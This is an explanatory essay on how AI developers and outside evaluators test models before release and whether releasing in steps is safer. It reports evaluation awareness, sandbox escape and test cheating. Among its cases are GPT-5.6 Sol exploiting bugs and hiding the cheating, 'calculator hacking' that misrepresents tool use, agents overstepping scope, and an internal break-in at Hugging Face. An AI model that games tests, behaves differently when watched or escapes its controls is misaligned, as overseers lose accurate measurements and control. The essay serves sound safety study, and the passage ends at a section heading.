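Testers may be able to estimate a rare risk without observing it. Two prompts can both produce a refusal even though one is much more likely to produce a harmful answer if tried again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference using each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can then use the riskiest prompts in a small test set to estimate how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

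The method converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small values. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of records and rare events, suggests that for the highest scores log S(ψ) is roughly a straight line, aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the score of the worst prompt among n, they extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a.

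Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the line predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then have an exponent of about −1.8, or a 1.7% chance of a harmful answer per attempt. Yet a tester with 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful answers.

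Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this kind of forecasting on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each prompt, then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

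The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These errors are less alarming than they sound because most of the probabilities were tiny.

In a more realistic check, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. Its advantage over the simpler method was smaller when no prompt in the test set had made the bad choice likely, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

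All of these experiments drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later tested the method on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It used prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050 and was too low by a factor of about 60.

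In their analysis, some of the error is noise from the choice of test prompts, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The rest depends on the model. If the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, the forecast is too low. It can be far too low if users send a rare kind of prompt that the test set doesn't contain, because the line then describes only the other kinds. This probably helps explain why the earlier results were better, since Jones and colleagues had one model write all the prompts for a given substance, while real users' prompts vary much more.

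Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecasts' squared error to about a third. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that the training might lower a model's risk score without making it safer.

Another obstacle is that measuring very small probabilities takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce that number by altering the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, which gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer according to how likely the original model would have been to write it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most frontier models.

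The same work shows that the result for a single prompt can change greatly when the prompt is reworded. Another model reworded each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering the original wording of one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance of answering the most effective rewording.

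### Use that the tests do not resemble

Larger samples and better forecasts help with rare failures of kinds the tests already cover. Developers usually test with prompts written for the purpose or with past conversations that went wrong. These prompts are useful for provoking severe failures but are a poor guide to how a model will behave in ordinary use.

OpenAI has tried replaying real conversations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and the old model's last answer, and had a new model write a replacement. A grading model then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad answers was used to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

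OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested the replay on several GPT-5 models. When the real rate of a kind of harmful content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4 the replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, because many of the rates had barely changed.

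The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to technical differences between the replay and the real ChatGPT, rather than to changes in what users asked, and think engineers can fix much of it. They finalized their forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts included a change to the method made after GPT-5.4 had come out. The study therefore tests how well the method predicts, but does not show what warnings OpenAI had before launch.

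Replayed conversations also come from users of the previous model, who may not yet have tried what the new one makes possible. Sheahan and Carroll's results suggest that this can make replay much less accurate for newer kinds of use. When they replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with OpenAI's recent models, the rates of most kinds of misbehaviour were surprisingly close to those in real use. For the six kinds most closely tied to tool use and longer tasks, the errors in the estimated rates were about 37 times larger. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, so the sample contained very little of that work.

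### Long conversations and long tasks

Bing's chatbot became hostile in long sessions, and OpenAI's long-running model lost track of its instructions as tasks went on. Most of the methods described above examine one answer at a time, so they could easily miss both faults. OpenAI's replay also produces only one new answer per conversation. The company says early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve its estimates, but it was estimating the average rate of known misbehaviour, not the rate of faults that take hours to develop.

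Even a constant risk adds up over a long task. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, it has about a 5% chance of doing so at least once in 500 steps. Testers could account for this by counting steps instead of tasks. But if the risk grows as the model forgets its instructions or meets more obstacles, they have to run the whole task, because the late steps are more dangerous than the early ones.

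Long tasks make the necessary sample sizes much harder to reach. Running 300,000 eight-hour tasks would occupy 1,000 copies of a model for 100 days, which is longer than most of the recent gaps between flagship releases.

A realistic long task also needs files, websites and other services that respond to what the model does. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that testers are trying to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools. They gave the second model a copy of the relevant code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to some services. A third model then saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and had to choose the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% before these improvements. The result is promising, but it comes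 from OpenAI employees' programming sessions, for which the company had a full copy of the code.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. More tests of the same kind would then measure its behaviour in tests more precisely, but could still miss how it behaves in real use.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also checked how often its reasoning mentioned being tested for good behaviour and how often it reasoned about the people or systems overseeing it.

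| Source of the record | GPT-5.2 calls it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

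GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious signs to recognise tests, such as exam-style questions or instructions to save an answer in a file called solution.py. The first column shows what it can recognise when asked, but it may not consider all of this while working. Recognising a maths exam does little harm, because a model has no obvious reason to solve problems differently in one, but tests of honesty or obedience are more vulnerable.

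Some evidence suggests that a model's recognition of a test changes the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. When researchers weakened the model's internal signal for being in a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Weakening that signal may have other effects, so 8% is not necessarily the model's rate in real use, but the zero result was clearly too reassuring.

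Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable measure of how often it can recognize a test. The UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after each interaction, whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Judged only by its unprompted remarks, the newer model would have seemed less aware of being tested.

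*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would correctly pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may have partly picked up differences in topic or format, so the result doesn't prove that the models recognized they were being tested. The paper also reports that evaluation awareness appears to increase with model size, which would make the problem worse with each generation.

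Replaying real conversations avoids most of the cues, as the table shows, but it works only for situations that already occur in ordinary use. To find out whether a model would help with a weapon or try to escape its controls, testers usually have to invent a scenario, and these scenarios are the easiest for models to recognise as tests.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, and before 2022 nobody knew to test GPT-3 by asking it to think step by step. In the formula, the chance of noticing such a behaviour in a test is zero, so running more tests doesn't help.

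Automated auditing may help, because the auditor can look for anything strange instead of checking a fixed list. Williams and colleagues ran such an audit on replayed conversations and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before the model's release. Calculator hacking first appeared in that model and was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations with the GPT-5 models.

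This evidence is limited, as they acknowledge, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour they already knew about when they ran the audit. An auditing model can also miss the same problems as its makers. An auditor trained on the same kind of user feedback as GPT-4o might have rated each of its flattering answers acceptable.

Even a good audit of replayed conversations cannot measure very rare behaviours. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure those that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In the illustration, the four rarest groups, or 40 of the 70 behaviours, fall below that rate.

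### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025) and reported that testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time for reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called this reckless.

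When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks. The framework describes what OpenAI intends to test, so this reply does not show how many days the testers had.

The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. GPT-4 was a new generation, while many later releases rework an existing model, and it is reasonable to test a small revision for less time. The sources were anonymous, but there were eight of them, and OpenAI did not dispute the figures in its reported response.

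Evidence from 2026 suggests that outsiders still have little time to test models before release. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before its general release. ARC Prize had time to test only one reasoning setting of Claude Opus 5 before publishing its launch score. Some people who tried GPT-6.2 Astra early may not have had the final version. These cases don't show how much time the companies' own staff had, and they could have had much more.

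Developers can reasonably argue that the number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of how thorough it was. OpenAI says that when it tests a model by replaying conversations, coverage depends on computing power rather than on the effort of writing new tests. A company with enough chips can quickly run a million replays, which no team could have done by hand for GPT-4.

If the amount of testing did fall in proportion to time, cutting six months to one week would leave time for only one twenty-sixth as many tests. In the illustration, about 14 more of the 70 behaviours would be undiscovered at launch, and the public would find nearly all of those 14 within a day. More computing power could make up for this loss, but it helps less with work that happens in sequence, such as following up an odd result, designing a new test, changing the model and testing it again. For example, when OpenAI's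 expert testers felt that GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off, they needed time to find out why.

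## Does the next model arrive before the last one is understood?

Whether the next model arrives before the last one is understood depends on what people need to know about a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently replaced their most capable models about every ten weeks. ARC Prize published a benchmark score for GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched, but outside tests for dangerous abilities usually take weeks. Research on models in medicine or teaching is typically about a year behind the frontier by the time it appears, and nobody has yet explained how any frontier model works inside.

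### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores usually arrive in time. About a week after Astra came out, outside researchers had run it on 37 tests of what it can work out without writing down its reasoning, as they describe in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, and they already held the top two places on the ECI when Epoch AI published Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

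But when a model gets nearly every question on a test right, its score gives only a minimum for its ability. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, while GPT-5.5 had done so on 4. A high rank is also a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a similar gap in data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. He makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has not published figures of the same quality.

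### Outside tests for dangerous abilities

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether models could carry out long technical projects by themselves. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

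METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure each model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first try the model on a small set of tasks to learn how it behaves and choose a harness. They then make about 1,000 runs, repeat any that break, and review by hand those in which the model may have cheated. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has only about 30 people and gets free computing credits from AI companies. METR warns that it may skip some releases.

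The table compares the dates when METR added models to its public chart with their release dates.

| Model | Released | Added to METR's chart | Delay | Developer's next main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 3 Feb 2026 | 77 days | Gemini 3.1 Pro, after 93 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 25 days | Opus 4.6, after 73 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 4 Feb 2026 | 55 days | GPT-5.3-Codex, after 56 days |
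| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 days | Opus 4.7, after 70 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 days | GPT-5.4, after 28 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 55 days | Gemini 3.5 Flash, after 89 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 36 days | GPT-5.5, after 49 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | Not by 2 Sep 2026 | | Opus 4.8, after 42 days |
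| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | Not by 2 Sep 2026 | | GPT-5.6, after 77 days |

METR added each of the seven models it measured to its results before that model's successor came out, though for GPT-5.2 the gap was only a day. It was sometimes faster in 2025, when it added o3 on launch day and Sonnet 4.5 a day after launch. Since the work takes at least a week, METR must have had access to those two models before their release.

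But it added nothing to the chart between 8 May and 2 September 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.8, Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

Part of the problem is that METR was running out of hard tasks. It can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough of them, and most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. In March METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and on 8 May it listed the result with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long.

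METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 13 days before the public launch. Sol had cheated more than any public model METR had tested. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide the cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol's time horizon was anywhere from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and that METR considered no figure in that range reliable. METR still judged that Sol was not far above the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. Outsiders therefore assessed the main safety question before launch, but they had to rely on judgement because they had no usable measurement.

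On 20 November, METR published new results that included much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That result came 78 days after Astra's launch and three days after OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

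The new tasks also revealed weaknesses that the old ones could not. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This partly answers Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that the original tasks were too unlike real work. A computer could score all of them, none involved dealing with other agents, and few penalized mistakes.

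From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed the company's staff. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 during those 11 weeks. It had the right to censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

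METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that such a speed-up leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. The time between releases of the most capable public models has not shortened so far, and the top ECI score has risen at a steady rate. But METR's data included three internal models better than any public one. If the estimate is right, successive models will differ more, and outsiders will have more to check in the same ten weeks.

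### Research in the fields where people use models

Doctors, teachers and lawyers need to know how well a model does their kind of work, which general benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities don't measure. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far academic research on such questions trails the best models. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a practical task and gave a numerical result. They used a language model to extract the details from each title and abstract, and checked a sample by hand.

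The study compared the model with the highest ECI score in each paper with the best model available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated. About one paper in six had tested the best model then available. The gap widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication. In the first quarter of 2026, the strongest model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024.

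These figures depend on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyse give that date. For the rest, the researchers assumed that the test happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The table shows how the result changes with this assumption. The last column converts points into time, using the frontier's recent rate of 14 to 15 points a year.

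| Date of the test | Median gap | Equivalent in recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be the day of publication | 14.84 points | 12 to 13 months |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 points | 8 to 9 months |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 points | About 3 months |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 points | About 3 months |

The gap is much smaller in the 746 papers that state a date. One likely reason is that many tests happened more than 180 days before publication. An earlier test date means a smaller gap because the best model available a year before publication was weaker than the best one six months later. Assuming a delay of 365 days gives almost the same result as using the stated dates, which fits this explanation.

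But the 746 papers may also be unrepresentative. Medical researchers gave a date in 28% of their papers, and coding researchers in only 5%. The papers with readable full text also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, when gaps were smaller. The typical gap at the time of testing is therefore probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points. The gap at publication matters more to someone reading a new paper, and it is about a year of recent progress.

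The conversion into months is only rough for older papers, because the frontier moved about half as fast before the spring of 2024. At that rate, 10.45 points is nearly a year and a half of progress. Faster progress also widens the gap in points even if researchers take no longer than before. That probably doesn't explain all of the widening, because a separate survey of 11,628 publications on language models in medicine, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, measured the delay in time and also found it growing.

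Slower releases would not close the whole gap, because many researchers choose a weaker model when a stronger one is available. In 4,014 papers, the developer had released a better model from the same family within 90 days of the one tested. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. That figure depends heavily on GPT-4's release date, because most of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and the better model was GPT-4. Correcting the date by one day reduces the median to 8.54. Price and limited access may explain these choices, but the study did not measure researchers' reasons.

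Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that the papers' findings are wrong. A careful result about GPT-4o remains true of that model, but readers may mistakenly apply it to newer ones. Researchers encourage this when they draw conclusions about "AI" in general, as an estimated 52.5% of abstracts do. The study found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones.

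People who summarise research for governments also struggle to keep up with new models. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, when models trained to reason at length were still new. By October such models were routine, and the report's leaders published an extra update because one report a year was too slow, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

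### Explanations of how a model works inside

If understanding a model means being able to explain its behaviour from its inner workings, the next model always arrives before the last one is understood. Most outsiders cannot try to explain the leading models this way, because the developers keep the weights private. The public weights of other models helped Rumbelow and Watkins find strings that made GPT-3 behave strangely, but that was only one minor fault.

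Methods for looking inside models may outlast the models themselves. For example, researchers used the same kind of simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to detect test prompts.

### What carries over to the next model

The critics' argument is strongest if each release makes earlier findings useless. Whether a finding still applies to the next model probably depends on which part of training produced the trait it describes. Models built on the same base share what they learnt in pre-training, but post-training can change their manner with every update.

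Some of what researchers learned about GPT-3 also held for later models. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on many language benchmarks, so GPT-3's scores on them were a rough guide to InstructGPT's. ChatGPT also had trouble with many of the strange strings that GPT-3 mishandled. Behaviour can change much faster. A measurement of GPT-4o's flattery from March 2025 would have been wrong from the April update until OpenAI reversed it.

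Behaviour often changes less than that. When OpenAI replayed real conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour, the forecast was no more accurate than assuming no change. But measurements of an older model can't reveal a fault that only its successor has. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a thorough study of GPT-5 would not have found it.

Findings can also stop being true because the developer acts on them. In an incident that METR investigated, OpenAI's agents faced an impossible task, looked for a way out and collaborated on an unapproved message board. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is fair only if OpenAI tested both models the same way. Astra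 may also have recognised the test, since GPT-5.2 could identify almost every artificial test that OpenAI showed it. Sol's result was therefore a poor guide to Astra's on this test, but Astra's 0.0% may not hold in real use.

Abilities carried over unevenly from Sol to Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task and Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes. Sol's score was a decent guide to Astra's there, but not on ARC Prize's standard test of unfamiliar games, where Astra scored eight times as much. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the two models share a base model, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from post-training.

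Findings about what models cannot do can quickly go out of date. In a study that METR published in July 2026, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very efficient, and each run could cost up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. A conclusion based on GPT-5 that models could not do this work would have been wrong within nine months. Fable 5 had already come out by the time METR published, so even the newer models in the study were no longer the latest.

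Researchers therefore don't have to start over with each new release. They keep their tests even when the old results no longer hold, and rerunning a test is much quicker than discovering that it is needed. OpenAI learned that it should test for flattery only after a public failure, but it can now run that test on every model. Reusing a test saves less time when models already pass nearly all of it, as METR found when it had to build longer tasks.

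### Retired models and repeat studies

To test whether a result still holds for a new model, a researcher ideally runs the old and new models under the same conditions. Once the developer has closed access to the old model, outsiders can only compare the new one with published figures, which may come from a different prompt or harness. Evaluators who introduce harder tasks also need access to old models, because they can't score them directly on the new scale without running them again.

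Retirement also limits the time researchers have to check each other's work. Suppose a team tested GPT-5 in February 2026, six months after its launch, and published the results in August. A second team would have had about four months to notice the paper, find money and people, and repeat the tests before OpenAI shut the model down on 11 December. After that, it could still repeat the study on a newer model, but a different result would not show whether the first team had made a mistake or the models differed.

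Many studies are hard to repeat even while the model is available. Of the 3,052 full-text papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could check, only 36 (about 1.2%) gave all the settings that applied to the model, such as whether it could use tools or reason at length before answering. Many researchers write only "ChatGPT", a name that has covered dozens of versions. Better record-keeping would take almost no effort and would solve this part of the problem however quickly new models are released.

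Researchers can store models with public weights and run them for as long as they like, even after the developer retires them. But the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not have public weights, so researchers often have to choose between results that others can check in five years and results about the models most people use now.

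## Is releasing in steps safer than waiting?

A developer that cannot fully test a model before launch could hold it back until somebody understands it better. OpenAI argues that this would do more harm than good, because developers learn how to make the next model safe largely by watching people use the current one.

### OpenAI's case

The argument for releasing in steps began with OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which describes almost two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and then Codex. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex. It stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, but many were doing things it hadn't expected or had thought would be rare, such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. Its staff also found that academic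 tests often didn't measure the problems they saw in practice.

OpenAI applied some of these lessons to later models. It had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it filtered toxic text out of the training data less strictly than it might have. It removed more of this text for later models, partly by using classifiers it had built to detect content that broke its rules.

This is decent evidence that use reveals kinds of misuse nobody predicted, but weaker evidence for releasing models widely or quickly. GPT-3 and InstructGPT both began as private trials, and developers had to join a waiting list for about 17 of the 21 months covered by the report, so most of the lessons probably came from a restricted group of customers.

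OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* drew on this experience to argue that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition lets people try the technology, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are still fairly low. Releasing weaker versions first should also leave fewer situations in which developers have only one chance to get something right. OpenAI said it would significantly change this policy if the dangers of release, such as helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

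In its 2025 statement of principles, OpenAI connects the policy to a view of how AI progresses. If AGI arrives in a single leap, developers can learn little about it from today's models, and the best they can do is practise being careful. If progress is continuous, each model resembles the next, and OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI allows that some models may become too risky to release in the usual way. It might then restrict them to trusted users, or release tools and technologies that a model has developed without releasing the model itself.

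In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) puts more weight on society's need to prepare. He argues that no company can defend everyone against a new pathogen, so others need time to understand each level of capability and build defences. He adds that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy.

Whether releasing in steps is safer depends largely on whether progress is continuous in the way that matters for safety. The steady rise of the ECI suggests that progress is continuous on average, but a safeguard can fail suddenly even if ability grows smoothly. OpenAI's long-running model got past a sandbox that had contained its earlier models. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, similarly expects "phase changes", points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He still supports iterative deployment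 for now, with proper precautions, as long as developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

### The gap between internal and public models

A company that delays a release can still use the model itself. Acharya and Delaney say in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them to the public. On 7 April 2026, for example, Anthropic published a 244-page safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Its staff had been using a first version since 24 February. *The Deferral Trap* explains that Anthropic also gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers built models with similar hacking abilities.

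Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates the resulting gap from a chart in METR's review of Anthropic. Between late February and late September 2026, the company's best internal model scored an average of about five points higher than its best public one on the chart's capabilities index. If a point on that index represents about as much progress as a point on the ECI, the gap was roughly four months of progress.

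*Beware delaying public deployment*, written in June 2026, argues that such gaps are dangerous. If a company delays only the public release, its staff and its AI systems keep working on the next model, so the gap widens. Governments and the public then learn later what AI can do, and a few people control abilities that nobody else has. Outside researchers also miss the chance to study the model or use it for defence.

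If a developer waits longer between releases, people have to adjust to a larger change at once. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, a developer that releases its best model every ten weeks raises the public frontier by just under three points each time. If it waited a year, a single release would raise the frontier by all 14 points.

The essay focuses mainly on risks inside the company. An AI system that automates research could have goals its developers don't want and pass them on to its successor. Blocking the successor's release might then come too late, because the successor could deceive its testers or escape. The essay therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

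The essay concedes that delaying the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe would probably reduce misuse in the near term. It considers the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, and thinks delay would probably, but not certainly, be harmful in the longer run. It also describes a strategy that might work better against misuse for some years, in which companies never release frontier models and defenders always have stronger systems than attackers. That would be expensive and take great discipline, and society could be unprepared if public models later improved suddenly.

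Public release can also speed up AI development, because rivals can use the model in their own research or train new models on its outputs. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release, but its guess is that the benefits are larger.

An incident in July 2026 shows that keeping a model inside a company doesn't make it safe. During an internal cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The internal test apparently had weaker safeguards.

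METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that outsiders could steal an unreleased model or employees could misuse it. In November 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson made the same general point, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*.

The Hugging Face incident supports better safeguards during development at least as strongly as it supports earlier public release, and it doesn't show that an earlier release would have helped. According to AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build its successor. A company could follow this principle by releasing the model sooner or by waiting longer before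 using it in research.

What a company hopes to gain from release also matters. *Beware delaying public deployment* claims that giving access only to selected partners loses most of the benefits. That seems too pessimistic about finding faults, since a limited group of employees discovered the long-running model's behaviour and OpenAI learned a great deal from GPT-3's early customers. The claim is more convincing about helping society adapt, because people can't prepare for abilities they have never seen.

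### The public bears the risk

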